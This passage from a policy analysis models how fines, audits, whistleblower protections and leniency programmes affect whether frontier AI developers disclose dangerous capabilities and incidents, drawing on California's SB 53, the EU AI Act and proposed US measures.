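In the Gujarat trial, auditors under the ordinary system, in which plants chose and paid them, reported about 35% of violations, while those in the reformed system reported about 86%. If the accord's auditors checked every capability report and performed like the first group, exposure would have to cost a concealer about $74 million on top of the $40 million burden to deter concealment. If they performed like the second group, $7 million would be enough. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that better rules for choosing and paying auditors could partly substitute for a large fine. Companies that hire their own auditors under the accord are closer to Gujarat's ordinary system.

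Government testers can have conflicting interests too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the federal AI testing centre, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the arrangement raised concerns about that independence. A White House that wants to keep America ahead of China might not welcome a finding that delays an American model. It might also want early warning of a dangerous model, so closer supervision could push the centre's findings in either direction.

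#### Protection without a reward

SB 53 is also meant to make detection more likely through reports from insiders. It bans retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation.

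SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 offers no reward for information.

Suppose 20 employees know that a capability report is false, and there are no audits. Each employee would need a 17% chance of speaking up to reach the 98% chance of discovery that California's $1 million fine requires. With the maximum European fine, a chance of about 0.13% each would be enough. Protections that make employees slightly more willing to come forward could therefore have a large effect in Europe and almost none in California, unless exposure also costs the developer much more than the fine.

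### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

A developer that regrets an earlier false report has nothing to gain by confessing if it would pay the same fine as a developer that gets caught. Waiving the fine gives it a reason to confess, but the strength of that reason depends on the size of the fine. With a $40 million burden, a full waiver in California would lower the chance of discovery needed to make confessing worthwhile from 100% to 98%. In Europe, waiving the maximum fine would lower it to 2.6%.

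Neither system offers such a waiver. SB 53 has no reduced penalty for self-reporters, although the attorney general could decide not to sue. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine, but the AI Act specifies no particular discount for self-reporting. Because a developer can't predict the discount, it can't easily factor it into a decision to report. The American cartel programme avoided that problem by making immunity automatic, which made the programme attractive.

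SB 53 does more to reduce r, the reporting charge. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public records requests, so a developer can inform the state without immediately informing its competitors. A developer can also file an early report and amend it as it learns more. The state's annual public reports, starting in 2027, will include only combined, anonymous information about incidents. But officials can share individual reports with other agencies, including federal ones, which could then investigate the developer.

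#### From a warning to an offer

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House task force called incident reporting a national security obligation. Its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). In the model, a duty with no penalty leaves S at zero, unless companies expect the government to punish them some other way.

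When the task force met on 12 November, members discussed leniency for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. According to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune on the administration's statement, they discussed ways for these providers to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The statement also described progress towards national standards for AI developers to report incidents.

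金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) reports that, according to an anonymous official, the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or more to encourage AI companies to report major incidents. The official argued that existing standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

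The administration's statement supports leniency for the victims of attacks. Leniency for the developers whose models might carry out those attacks appears only in the anonymous account, which is better evidence of what officials were considering than of any protection a developer could rely on.

If agencies adopt a limit, its effect will depend on who qualifies. Suppose fixing the cause of an incident costs a developer 40, and the fine is 20 if the developer reports the incident and 100 if it is caught hiding it. Suppose also that a developer caught hiding an incident has to fix the cause as well as pay the fine.

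| Limit on regulatory penalties | Calculation | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 140 | 43% |
| 5, for developers that report | 45 / 140 | 32% |
| 5, for all developers | 45 / 45 | 100% |

A limit that covers only developers that report lowers r and encourages disclosure, but one that covers everyone also lowers S, which in the example removes the reason to report. A law would therefore need to make the limit conditional on a prompt and complete report, and withdraw it from a developer that hid something important.

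A limit that lasts 12 months could also encourage developers to disclose old incidents before it expires, but only if they believed that the government would let it lapse rather than extend it.

#### No general liability shield

Less than two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a "liability shield" for AI companies. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, Pringle (2026) quotes him as saying that the government could not absolve the companies of responsibility. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and called a shield "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

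The two positions are compatible if the November limit covers only penalties from regulators and only for companies that report. A company could then avoid a fine for an incident it disclosed promptly and still owe compensation to anyone the incident harmed. A general shield would protect a company whether or not it had told the truth, which would reduce what it risks by concealing an incident and weaken its incentive to prevent harm.

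A candid report could still help victims or shareholders sue, so waiving regulatory fines may remove only a small part of r. Confidentiality could remove more of it, but could also keep useful evidence from people with a legitimate claim.

A 2015 federal law also affects r by protecting companies that share information about cybersecurity threats with one another and the government. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the law was due to expire in December. Without that protection, a company that found signs of an attack by an AI agent would have more reason to consult its lawyers before warning anyone.

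On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors commonly consider compliance programmes when they decide on charges and penalties, so a developer that pays for good testing could face a lower S if something later goes wrong. That is reasonable if the developer made an honest mistake, but a discount for good testing would wrongly reward a developer that hid the results.

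### Proposals for safe harbours and investigations

The conditional safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would lower r for developers that report their own violations and leave S unchanged for those that don't. It would also give developers a reason to pay for audits, since only violations found through systematic auditing would qualify.

Regulators could exclude serious cases from the leniency programme. This would stop companies from escaping punishment for grave misconduct, but the programme would then miss the most important violations. The EPA's Audit Policy had similar exclusions and attracted mostly paperwork violations. A regulator could instead waive the fine even in serious cases, but require every safeguard that the threshold calls for and let victims sue. The cost of the safeguards would still deter some developers from reporting.

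Some proposals offer protection from lawsuits as well as from fines. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts conventional liability, which deters harm by threatening penalties and compensates victims, with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. In principle, immunity encourages openness by reducing r, but broad immunity could also reduce S.

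If a concealer caught in California would pay a fine of 1 and lose 119 in lawsuits, the required chance of discovery is 25%. If the developer gained immunity from those lawsuits by agreeing to an audit, and kept it after lying to the auditor, the required chance would rise to 98%. The audit would be certain to take place, but it would have to expose almost every understatement. If lying ended the immunity, the required chance would stay at 25%.

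#### Learning from incidents

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) focuses on finding out what happened in an incident. It notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learned.

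OpenAI's notification to the EU is limited evidence of what the AI Act can compel. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also contrasts the notification with the gaps in American state laws, but its full title ends with "If We're Lucky". The Act may not have covered the breach, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test, because it regulates companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. OpenAI also had little to lose by telling a regulator, since it had already announced the incident publicly.

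GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the model, this raises S from zero for incidents that developers can legally withhold today. Other recommendations would raise d. Developers would have to preserve specified data, so keeping thin records to avoid detection would itself be a violation, even if nobody could reconstruct the original incident. Investigators would need more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, and independent experts would investigate sufficiently serious incidents.

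Investigations also raise r for companies that report. Safe harbours, which GovAI recommends piloting to encourage early and candid reports, could offset some of this increase. A pilot would be easier to evaluate if a regulator waived penalties for a randomly chosen group of reporting duties or periods.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) says voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and favours mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. This objection to relying on goodwill applies less to a safe harbour within a mandatory system. Arnold also calls for greater visibility into how companies use their models internally, which would help authorities notice incidents that no outsider had seen.

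#### More verification

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) put more weight on p and d. They explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

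Supporters' main argument for starting with disclosure is that AI changes quickly. Detailed rules adopted too early could entrench ineffective practices, but waiting could leave the public exposed. Reports give legislators evidence they can use to write better rules later. The inspection models suggest that this evidence may be unreliable when fines are small, because the companies supplying it lose more by reporting a dangerous capability than they risk by hiding it. Stronger verification would reduce the problem, but with a $1 million fine it would have to be almost perfect. A higher fine would let California get useful evidence from less accurate audits.

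The later careers of the report's contributors also show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread knowledge, and they don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they make it harder to find auditors who have never worked for a developer and don't expect to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for this reason.

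The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would require a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it earns much money.

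Ongoing assessment would raise p and could catch an understatement before a launch, while the developer still had the burden to bear. Licensing could improve d, because the government could revoke the licence of a verification organisation that ignored a problem. But only about five companies would fall into the top tier, so a verification organisation might depend on one of them for much of its income. If these organisations were assigned to developers and paid from a common fund, as in Gujarat, they would have less reason to please a client.
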